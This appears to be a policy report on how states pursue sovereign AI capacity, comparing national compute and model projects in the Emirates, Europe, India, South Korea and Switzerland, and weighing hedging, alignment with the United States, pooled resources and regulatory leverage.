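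A second AI supplier would be harder to build than a second navigation system. A phone can use GPS and Galileo together and finds its position more accurately with both, but a ministry that switches to a weaker national model gets worse answers every day in exchange for protection against a rare loss of access. Galileo was also still useful after its long development because navigation satellites had changed slowly. At the pace of AI since 2020, a model that arrived even two years after its rivals would be far behind the frontier. Allies that fear another order like the one in June are therefore more likely to keep open-weight models running as a fallback, as some have begun to do, than to build a frontier AI supplier of their own.

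## What states have gained by building their own AI capacity

A supplier's order to restrict access does lasting harm only if its customers cannot replace what they lose. Many governments have therefore begun sovereign AI projects, which use public money to bring compute, models or data under national control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists one such project outside the United States and China for January 2023. By mid-2026 there were 184 in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

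These projects have put computers on national territory, produced models for neglected languages and given engineers practice in running both. But most of them still rely on American technology, and none has produced a model as good as the best American or Chinese ones.

### What CNAS counts as sovereign AI

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it meets three tests. A government must back the project with a formal document, such as a law or contract, and with money, land, computing time or some other contribution. The project must explicitly aim to serve national security, the economy or the country's language and culture. It must also be big enough. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to infrastructure or $250,000 to models and data. The index excludes ordinary purchases of commercial AI services, as well as projects from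 before December 2022 unless they were later upgraded for AI.

The low thresholds let poorer countries appear in the index, but a small language dataset counts as much as a national supercomputer. Forty per cent of the countries have only one project. Investment is far more concentrated. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a poor measure of how many machines are running.

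More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all these projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of infrastructure projects. The real shares are probably higher, because CNAS can count only what governments disclose. A planned health AI centre in Santiago de Compostela, for example, lists only Spanish and European partners but has not specified its chips. The rules also require infrastructure to be inside the country or region but allow a foreign company to own and run it.

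About 40% of the model projects now train a model from scratch, the highest share so far, although the 21 that CNAS counts are closer to a third of its total. All of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Most other teams adapt a foreign open-weight model to local data. Of the 25 projects that name their base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries.

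### Emirati money and American chips

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024 (Joshi 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). Some of that money bought shares in American companies, so not all of it added to the country's own capacity. Emirati developers have released several open-weight models, including Falcon, Jais and K2 Think, partly to serve Arabic speakers.

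Abu Dhabi's government cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It runs on G42's infrastructure, but the American company Oracle provides and operates the cloud service. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion, or almost $900,000 per chip, so most of the money must pay for other things. The United Arab Emirates has also agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to $40 billion. At that price the full campus would cost nearly $200 billion, more than all the reported Emirati spending so far.

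Joshi argues that the Emirates have gained leverage by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms, because Washington now has something to lose if the relationship fails. The country has obtained more advanced chips than most dependent states, but it first had to accept Washington's conditions on G42. Joshi also finds that it has become more reliant on the United States as it has reduced its ties with China. Its spending has given it earlier access to American chips, but no other supplier could provide enough chips for the campus.

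The Emirates have also become a supplier themselves. G42 plans to build, own and operate AI facilities for other governments, starting with India.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union wants to build computing centres large enough to train big models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a plan for four or five "gigafactories" run by European-led consortia, each with about 100,000 processors. In November 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven, at a total cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. That is roughly €4.3 billion each, which is realistic given Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

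If the seven sites keep their planned size, they will have about 700,000 processors in total. Colossus 2, a single American data centre in Tennessee, already has about 550,000, and its owner plans to expand it to a million.

One gigafactory would still be a big step for European developers. With 100,000 H100s, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in less than five months, and newer chips would be faster. But frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so a frontier run one year later would occupy the same chips for about two years. To keep up, which would be harder, the consortia would have to keep replacing their chips or adding more, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

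The EU's gigafactories would also have to import their chips. In November 2025 President Emmanuel Macron of France asked the EU to include sovereignty criteria when it selects gigafactories, and to favour European suppliers in public purchasing, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Such criteria could favour European owners and operators, who would be harder for the US government to command than an American cloud company, but not a European alternative to Nvidia's chips, because nobody in Europe makes one in such numbers.

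### India's shared machines

India has eleven projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. The government launched its main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in 2024. By early 2026 the mission's shared computing facility had 38,000 GPUs, all from American firms. India has also spent heavily on making its own semiconductors, with limited results so far.

This is one GPU for every 37,000 Indians. If each chip were as fast as an H100, and all of them ran a model with 100 billion parameters around the clock, they could produce about 4,700 tokens a day per person. That is enough for four or five answers each, with no capacity left for training or AI agents.

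India's government has concentrated on uses that foreign companies neglect. It supports Sarvam, whose models cover all 22 of the country's official national languages and work with speech and images as well as text. Rural patients can use services built on these models to reach a doctor or get medical advice over WhatsApp, even with a slow connection. Joshi describes these services but gives no figures on how many people use them or whether their health improves. The services are still a plausible gain, because a patient who cannot read English may get little from a more capable model that handles her language badly.

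In February 2026 India agreed to host a supercomputer that the Emirates will pay for. The Emirati company G42 will build it with an Emirati university and Cerebras, an American chip company. It will operate under Indian rules, which require the data to stay in the country. India gains computing power and keeps legal authority over its use, but it will depend on an Emirati owner as well as American suppliers. An American export order could still prevent the owner from adding or replacing chips.

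India has fewer suppliers to choose from than it did when IBM left in 1978, so it rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft while it builds up the parts it can do well.

### South Korea's moving target

South Korea has come closer to building competitive models than any of the others. In June 2025 it launched a national competition to produce a model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's best, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage.

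The telephone company SK Telecom led one team and trained its first entry, A.X K1, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion of them for each token. It trained on 10 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its training took 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴, operations. Grok 4 took roughly 250 times as many. SK Telecom published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use or change them.

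By August 2026 four teams were left. A start-up called Motif Technologies scored highest, with 47 points on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The others scored 37, 35 and 31 (Lee 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. The ministry eliminated it anyway, because experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 points and the ministry judged the model less useful in practice (scoring described in Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif objected, but the other three teams went on to the final stage.

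The decision exposed a conflict in the programme's aims. Dropping the strongest contender made little sense if the government mainly wanted to catch up with the leaders. But if it wanted Korean companies and ministries to use Korean AI, benchmark scores were a poor way to set the target.

The ministry said in August that the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first stage. Two months later it acknowledged that rapid progress abroad, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had changed the competition and made the 95% target harder to reach. It decided to continue the contest but aim the models at industry and public services. Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the ministry will begin a separate frontier programme in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion).

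In the second half of 2026 the government is lending each remaining team chips that would rent for about 40 billion won ($30 million) (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). The new frontier programme is much larger. It will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won on training data, with matching money from private companies (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). More than four-fifths of the public money for a national frontier model will go on American-designed machines. The programme's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models.

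Korean experts doubt that the country needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and ministries to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, leaving the older project without users. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the original project was also supposed to reach the frontier, and that the frontier will have moved by next year. But the government can afford to try. In November it announced a plan to nearly double its spending on AI, chips and data centres to 21.3 trillion won, or about $16 billion, in 2027 (Stan 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*).

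South Korea also has chip designers that could eventually reduce its dependence. Upstage, one of the three finalists, works with FuriosaAI, and SK Telecom's team includes Rebellions. Even if the two designers' chips never match Nvidia's for training, they could take over some inference.

### A small Swiss model that found a use

Switzerland has spent far less and does not claim to be near the frontier. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained its model, Apertus, from scratch and released it in 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eightieth of the number used to train Grok 4.

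Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton of Ticino trained Apertus further to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the resulting model translates them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Officials can translate these documents without sending them to a foreign company.

This comparison covers one task and one competitor, and Llama Scout was not among the best models even when Meta released it. The canton could also have kept its documents private by running someone else's open-weight model on its own machines. But the Swiss teams published their training data and methods along with the weights, so officials can check what went into the model. The teams can also train a successor if Meta and the Chinese companies stop publishing their weights.

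### Sovereignty as a product

American companies now sell products to governments that want their own AI capacity. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a July 2026 review by Stanford University researchers (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), found Nvidia "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries, and 18 projects under a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Nvidia's sales to sovereign AI projects reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, according to the review.

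Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the products give governments some real control but often rearrange their dependence instead of ending it.

| Product | What the buyer gains | What it still needs from the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI factory | Machines on its territory, often run by a national telephone company | New chips, and software that is expensive to replace |
| American-run cloud with extra controls | Local data storage and sometimes its own encryption keys | Continued service |
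| American cloud technology run by a local partner | Local staff and legal authority over daily operations | Software and updates |
| Disconnected cloud | A system that can run without a link to the seller | Updates and replacement hardware |
| OpenAI for Countries | Local access and versions adapted to national needs | The model, which the buyer cannot inspect or keep |

Many of these products protect the secrecy of data better than they protect access to the service. If a ministry holds the encryption keys, Microsoft cannot read its stored files but can still stop the service. Microsoft and Amazon have both promised European customers that they would go to court to challenge an order to suspend service. But a court challenge takes time, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order of June 2026.

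In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology under French control. An American demand for data would have less force against S3NS than against a cloud that Google ran itself. S3NS could probably keep operating for a while after a break with Google, though it would eventually need new software.

Sellers can also withdraw for business reasons. OpenAI shelved a large British data-centre project in 2026 without any order from the US government. Governments that turn to smaller local companies still depend on foreign suppliers, since Meinhardt and colleagues found that these companies also relied on foreign chips, clouds or models.

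The brief relies mainly on company announcements, and its researchers did not test whether a "disconnected" cloud would keep working. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the brief's four authors is a consultant to Google. The brief's criticism of the products is more convincing because it runs against the sponsors' interests, but these ties are a reason for caution about its advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers.

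### Running a model and training one

A government that says it wants sovereign AI may mean any of several things, and their costs differ greatly. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish them and estimate what each would cost a state that starts with little. The table adds their figures for frontier training.

| Control over | What the state needs | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Its own machines, running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
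| Data | Legal authority over training data and users' data, and the right to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and administrators |
| Evaluation | Staff who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| An adapted national model | Further training of an open-weight model on local languages or subjects | Less than $10 million per model |
| Frontier training | A very large cluster, research staff and repeated training runs | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model in 2026, and $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027 |

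These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the cost of frontier training excludes building the cluster. Still, the gap between the cost of running a frontier model and the cost of training one is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were far off. After a cut-off, a state that controls only inference can keep using the models it has, but it would also need to control training to make new ones.

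States can also evaluate frontier models without building their own. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Chinese and American frontier models in detail, although no British-owned company has built one. Its staff can tell ministers how dangerous a model is, or whether a cheaper one would do the same job. Tests of closed models depend on the developers' cooperation, so the institute could lose some access in a serious dispute.

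Britain has largely chosen the cheaper kinds of control. It committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and by early 2026 that capacity had grown about tenfold. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users still lost access to Anthropic's models in June, as did everyone else.

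Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think that running models accounts for most of the economic value and nearly all of the legal risk, yet most announced funding goes towards training. A state probably gets much more protection from its first $100 million of inference capacity than from paying for a tenth of a frontier training run, except in cyber defence, where new models matter most.

### Insurance, skills and the money spent on them

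The best argument for building AI capacity at home is that it insures against losing access to foreign AI and can recover part of its cost through everyday use. Suppose a government spends $50 million a year on a data centre and staff to run open models (all the numbers are invented). Losing foreign AI for a year would cost it $1 billion, and the home system would prevent $600 million of that loss. As insurance alone, the system is worth having if the chance of such a cut-off is above 50/600, or about 8% a year. If the machines also do everyday work that would otherwise cost $35 million a year in cloud bills, the net cost falls to $15 million and the break-even chance falls to 2.5% a year.

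A training programme that cost $3 billion a year would fail the same test even if a cut-off were certain, because the total loss from the cut-off would be only $1 billion. A large economy might have far more to lose, but it would also have to show that its own frontier model prevented much more of the loss than a free model it had already downloaded.

The value of skills is harder to measure. SK Telecom's engineers trained a very large model within a four-month project, and Motif reached the world's top ten with a small research staff. People who have done this can judge a foreign supplier's claims and keep a system running when the supplier leaves, as Indian officials and engineers did when IBM left. They are also the people foreign laboratories most want to hire. A state that trains them but cannot offer them interesting work or enough compute may be paying to train staff for Californian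 companies.

National projects may also improve a state's bargaining position. CNAS argued in August 2026 that even close allies will not accept complete dependence on American AI, and that Washington should make access more predictable if it wants to remain their main partner. If officials followed this advice, the projects would benefit every customer, including states that had built nothing. But the American chip rule of November 2026 made access harder for Singapore and Malaysia, which both have national projects.

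Serving local languages is a strong reason for a state to build its own AI, but it justifies only a modest budget. Sarvam and Apertus serve people and process documents that the largest companies have little reason to care about. A state can get much of the same benefit by adapting an open-weight model for a few million dollars. Training from scratch makes more sense where existing models have learned very little of a language, or where a government does not trust their training data.

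These gains have to be weighed against what else the money could buy. South Korea's $3.5 billion frontier budget would pay for ten states to each build a $300 million system for running models and spend $50 million on testing. Woodward and Rogoyski think that, for a country short of money, a pound spent on basic computer security almost certainly protects it better today than a pound spent on training models. They do not measure the returns, but their judgement is consistent with attacks so far, in which attackers using AI have mostly exploited basic weaknesses.

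## Hedging, alignment and alliances

A state that cannot build AI as good as the American or Chinese models can still choose whom it depends on. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies. A state can specialise in something the AI supply chain needs, align with the United States or China, share resources with other states, or hedge between suppliers. Specialisation gives a state something to bargain with. The other three depend on its choice of partners, and fail when those partners do not behave as expected.

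### Hedging among American suppliers

A state hedges by keeping several suppliers or fallbacks so that no single supplier can impose its terms. Chatham House gives the example of Japan, which relies on Nvidia chips and American cloud companies but also works with the domestic telecoms firm SoftBank and invests in Japanese-language models for government services. If one developer raises its prices, a ministry can take its work to another.

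A ministry can switch suppliers only if its software, data and staff have not adapted to a single one. Chatham House warns that such lock-in can build up unnoticed. It advises governments to buy only systems that work with competing products, to set money aside for a switch, and to negotiate with a substitute supplier in advance. These steps take skilled staff, so the strategy best suits countries that have them, such as Japan and Singapore.

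Having several suppliers offers little protection if one event can cut them all off. Suppose two American developers each have a 2% chance a year of withdrawing their service for their own reasons (all the numbers are invented). The chance of losing both in the same year is only 0.04%. But if there is also a 1% chance that Washington orders every American developer to stop, the risk of losing both rises to just over 1%, and adding a third American developer would barely reduce it. Adding a model from another country, or one the state had already downloaded, would reduce the risk more.

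Other developers were quick to point this out after the American order of June 2026. Uren reports that the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier performance without the risk of export controls. These teams must have started work well before the order, so the timing mostly reflects good marketing. Rio can nevertheless keep running its model whatever the American or Chinese government decides.

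Japan is less well hedged in chips. Its Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the project plans to train them on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Japanese models will make the country less dependent on American developers, but an American export order could still stop the project from expanding.

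### Whether China can be a second supplier

A full second supplier would have to offer chips and cloud services as well as models. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. Even if Huawei exported a quarter of its output, those exports would equal less than 1% of Nvidia's production. Chinese developers are short of chips and would probably want that quarter themselves.

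Huawei's chips are also slower. According to Epoch AI, the best of them, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, mainly because China cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could supply a few government data centres abroad but could not replace Nvidia for a whole country.

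Washington also discourages other countries from buying Huawei's chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could break American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The following week a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to deploy 3,000 Ascend units by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later.

China is a much stronger supplier of models, but it may start to restrict them. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover models that contain restricted technology when a company deploys them on servers abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology already public. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler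 licences. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

The draft is most permissive about online services, which give foreign users the least security because Beijing could order a company to switch them off. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier models for security risks, and keep the most sensitive ones at home. Foreign governments could still fall back on whatever models China releases, but these could lag further behind the frontier than the three to ten months measured so far.

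Chinese models can also create a new dependence. Lawfare compares them with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries. Ethiopia relied on one Chinese supplier for its national network, and it took years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, for the country to regain some bargaining power. A downloaded model is easier to replace than a telephone network, but a government that also takes Chinese cloud services, training and support could lose bargaining power as Ethiopia did.

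### American pressure to choose

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI cooperation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, the letter described joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, as a commitment that they could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China, but a month earlier President Xi Jinping had launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

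At the time, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. Its large reserves of critical minerals gave Washington a reason to tolerate this, and a country with less to offer might have had to choose. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Even unsent, it suggests that a state that hedges between the two powers may harm its relations with Washington.

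Pressure against Chinese models has met resistance in the United States. More than two dozen technology companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter opposing a ban on open weights, according to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. They also rejected the accusation that Moonshot had built its Kimi model on stolen material. For now, other governments can download Chinese models without breaking American law, but using Huawei's chips carries a legal risk.

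### What alignment buys

An aligned state commits to one producer's technology and hopes for better access, lower costs and protection in return. Chatham House's example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme led by OpenAI. The Emirates negotiated by offering money and energy. Chatham House describes alignment as a bet that the chosen power will stay willing and able to provide access.

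Iran's attacks in March 2026 showed that a supplier may be willing to provide computing power but unable to do so. The strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in its Emirati region and disrupted banking and payments, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Amazon normally offers customers backup in other countries, but Emirati rules on keeping data in the country limited the use of this backup. The rules gave the government more legal control over the data but made the outage worse.

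The United States now has a programme for countries that want to align with it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to sell foreign buyers complete packages of American technology, from chips to applications. The programme is now called American SI Exports because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Companies form consortia and compete for federal support. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia in November 2026 and promised them priority in export reviews. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead the consortia. The department planned to start accepting applications for specific foreign deals on 30 November, according to the Chinese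 news site Sina.

Federal support under the US AI Exports Program goes to the sellers. A buyer gets a ready-made package and perhaps a faster licence, but a priority review does not guarantee approval. It also covers only one sale, so Washington can still set new conditions for the next shipment. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, foreign customers would gain little by joining.

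CNAS argues that the programme's success may depend on whether it meets foreign governments' demands for more control. It recommends subsidies for confidential computing, which prevents an American cloud company from reading the data a government processes on its machines. It also wants the packages to include open-weight models and work for local firms. In Honduras, the Californian company MeetKai installed a national AI platform through the state telephone company, which involved Hondurans in running it. Of CNAS's proposals, only open-weight models would protect a buyer against a cut-off, since confidential computing hides the data but leaves the machines under American control.

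### Pax Silica and the question of access

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI. Its members are now about two dozen countries and the European Union, which joined in late June 2026 after France dropped its opposition. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default".

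Members of Pax Silica get a place in joint projects, which so far include a training scheme with Stanford University, a planned industrial park in the Philippines and a system for checking cargo in Panama. In return, the United States wants them to coordinate export controls and rely less on China for minerals, chips and models. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, finds few tangible results but considers the group the best placed of its kind.

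Pax Silica has little funding so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, about a twentieth of the cost of one of the EU's planned gigafactories. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of this the government had committed or spent. On 15 November ten members, including Japan, India, Singapore and the Emirates, signed a further declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups.

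Pax Silica is non-binding, so it cannot guarantee its members access. Japan and South Korea had joined before the order of June 2026, yet their citizens lost Anthropic's new models along with everyone else. One day after Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration, the Commerce Department published its new licence rule for five more countries, including Singapore (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Access can still be approved under a licence requirement, but if membership had carried a promise of access, Singapore would have been an obvious country to exempt.

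### The case for importing frontier AI

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should seek the kind of promise that Pax Silica lacks. He argues that they need the best AI because their companies will compete with foreign firms that have it, and their enemies will attack them with models almost as good. He thinks they cannot build it themselves, because even the most ambitious national projects would only match the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier. A new technique that needed less compute would probably still work better for whoever had more.

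Leicht worries most about governments that fund a national developer and then wait for it to catch up. Such a project fails slowly, because officials who have spent hundreds of millions will always be tempted to give it another year. They may also force ministries and companies to use an inferior product to keep the developer in business, as Brazil did with domestic computers in the 1980s. South Korea has partly avoided this problem by publicly changing its target, though it responded with a much larger frontier programme.

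Leicht's alternative is "compute for access". A government would offer sites and power for data centres, and American developers would sign long-term agreements to serve its ministries and companies. He distinguishes three risks that such agreements should address.

| Risk | What the supplier does | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Raises prices or offers a weaker version | Software that can switch between models |
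| Rationing | Moves scarce compute to uses it values more | Providers in several countries, and some domestic capacity |
| Cut-off | Ends access altogether | Secure data centres for the most sensitive work, and an allied developer such as France's Mistral as a fallback |

If computing power is rationed, even a small shortage can hurt foreign customers badly. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers use 70% of their capacity for customers at home and 30% for customers abroad. If capacity falls by a fifth and all customers share the loss in proportion, foreign customers lose 20% of their supply. If developers supply American customers first, foreign customers lose two-thirds. An importing state should therefore ask for a reserved share of capacity as well as a good price.

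Leicht's case against building frontier models is strong, given what training them costs. His claim that countries need the very best AI is more doubtful. He points to high-speed trading, where microseconds matter, but most companies and ministries do not compete on such thin margins. The argument is stronger for cyber defence, where a few months' lead can be decisive. He also admits that no contract can fully protect a state from being cut off. India, for example, had a thirty-year agreement for nuclear fuel, but an American law ended the deliveries.

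### The compute coalition

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the United States also needs its allies, because American data centres face local opposition and a shortage of electricity. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. The paper proposes a loose network of democracies that would approve one another's investments quickly, finance missing parts of the supply chain and work together on AI safety research.

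One study modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries to find out what makes a country attractive for such projects. In the United States, the data centre would be worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime. A one-year delay would reduce that value by about $550 million, more than if the price of electricity doubled. Data centres take about 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, and they take longest in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The figures depend on many assumptions, but they suggest that allies can attract data centres without large subsidies by speeding up permits and grid connections.

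A host country could tax and inspect the data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that even a country with a few per cent of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take it offline. That threat would be hard to use, because the host would need new American chips within a few years. Since the coalition would have no formal structure, American companies would not be obliged to serve allied customers in a shortage.

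### Pooling without the United States

Some governments want to pool resources without an American partner. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Each has companies and researchers that the other could use, but a declaration of intent does not oblige either to buy chips or share them in a crisis.

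A more ambitious Brookings proposal is for a group of countries, starting with Europe, Japan and South Korea, to share the largest training runs, data centres and testing, while each country builds its own applications. The group would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where American companies are less dominant and buyers may care more about security than price. China is already strong in robotics, so the group would avoid competing with it on cost.

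Brookings estimates that this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European governments can plausibly raise tens of billions. Every member state would have to agree to new EU revenue for a large joint loan. Brookings therefore suggests using public purchasing. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so 1% of that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for all the gigafactories. But if the shared products were worse than American ones, hospitals and railways would suffer, and Leicht's warning about protected national developers would also apply to a group of countries.

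Governments also compete to host shared data centres. The host gains jobs, tax revenue and legal control, and the other countries in the project have to trust it, as the members of the uranium company Eurodif had to trust France. EU members now argue over where to put such centres. The Commission opened its tender for AI gigafactories in July 2026, and Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028.

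The hardest question for states that pool their chips is who uses them first. Suppose ten states each contribute 10,000 H100s. Working alone, each would need about four years for a training run on the scale of Grok 4. If they connect all 100,000 chips and take turns, each run takes less than five months, but the last state still waits about four years for its model, as it would have alone. The states would do better to train one model together, if they could agree on what it should do and who could sell it.

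A shared reserve for emergencies works only if members do not all need it at once. If a single data centre fails, the others can take over its work. But if an American order cut off every member, each would need its full share on the same day, and none could borrow from the rest. Pooling would still lower the cost of staff and testing, but each state would need enough chips in the pool to run its own essential services.

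Brookings suggests giving members access in proportion to what they contribute and requiring a supermajority for large decisions, so that no country could block them alone. It compares two European precedents. Airbus had its own capital, a company responsible for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, produced standards and pilot projects but no serious competitor to the American companies. So far the Canadian-German alliance looks more like Gaia-X. An allied pool might also annoy Washington, since the State Department objected in its draft letter to "duplicative" initiatives in general, not just Chinese ones.

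### What different states can do

A rich ally, a Gulf state and a low-income state do not have the same choices.

| | Rich ally, such as Japan | Gulf state, such as the Emirates | Low-income state, such as Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Can pay for several suppliers, its own models and a domestic fallback | Can afford a second supplier, but American licence terms limit its use of Chinese hardware | Can download Chinese models but has few machines to run them |
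| Align | Has technology the United States needs, though no promise of access | Can trade money and energy for chips, with conditions | Gets aid and small projects, unless it has minerals or a useful location |
| Share | Can help pay for a pool and host part of it | Can finance a regional centre, but its neighbours face the same military risks | Needs others to pay and may come last in a shortage |
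| Main danger | An order that covers all American suppliers | New licence conditions, or an attack on its data centres | A supplier or donor that loses interest |

Rich allies can combine the strategies. Japan belongs to Pax Silica, buys American chips and builds its own models, and could also join a pool. The Emirates have taken alignment furthest and gained the most chips from it, but the Gulf cannot host the world's AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

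A low-income state has fewer options but needs less computing power. At the rate used earlier for a million public employees, serving 50,000 officials with a mid-sized open-weight model would take about 30 H100s. Several neighbouring states could share one centre of a few hundred chips if a written agreement reserved capacity for each. A donor could pay for the machines in a single grant, but the centre would also need steady electricity and engineers who stayed after the grant ran out.

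## What dependent states can bargain with: regulation, markets and supply-chain positions

A dependent state can bargain for better terms if it controls something its suppliers want. A state with a large market has regulatory leverage, the influence it gains by setting conditions for entry. Other states own or host stages of the supply chain that chip designers and AI developers depend on. In both cases, the state must be able to withstand the consequences of carrying out its threat.

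### When one market's rules change a product everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". Global companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make different products for different markets, as *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) summarises it. This happens only when the market is too valuable to leave, the regulator can enforce its rules, and a second version of the product would be expensive.

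Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in a market whose government demands a new safeguard (the numbers are invented). Adding the safeguard to its model worldwide would cost $100 million, while building a separate model for that market would cost $500 million. The developer will stay and change the model everywhere. If the government instead demands a report on the model's risks, the developer can write one for $5 million and leave its model unchanged elsewhere. In a country where it earns only $3 million, it would leave rather than spend $5 million on the report.

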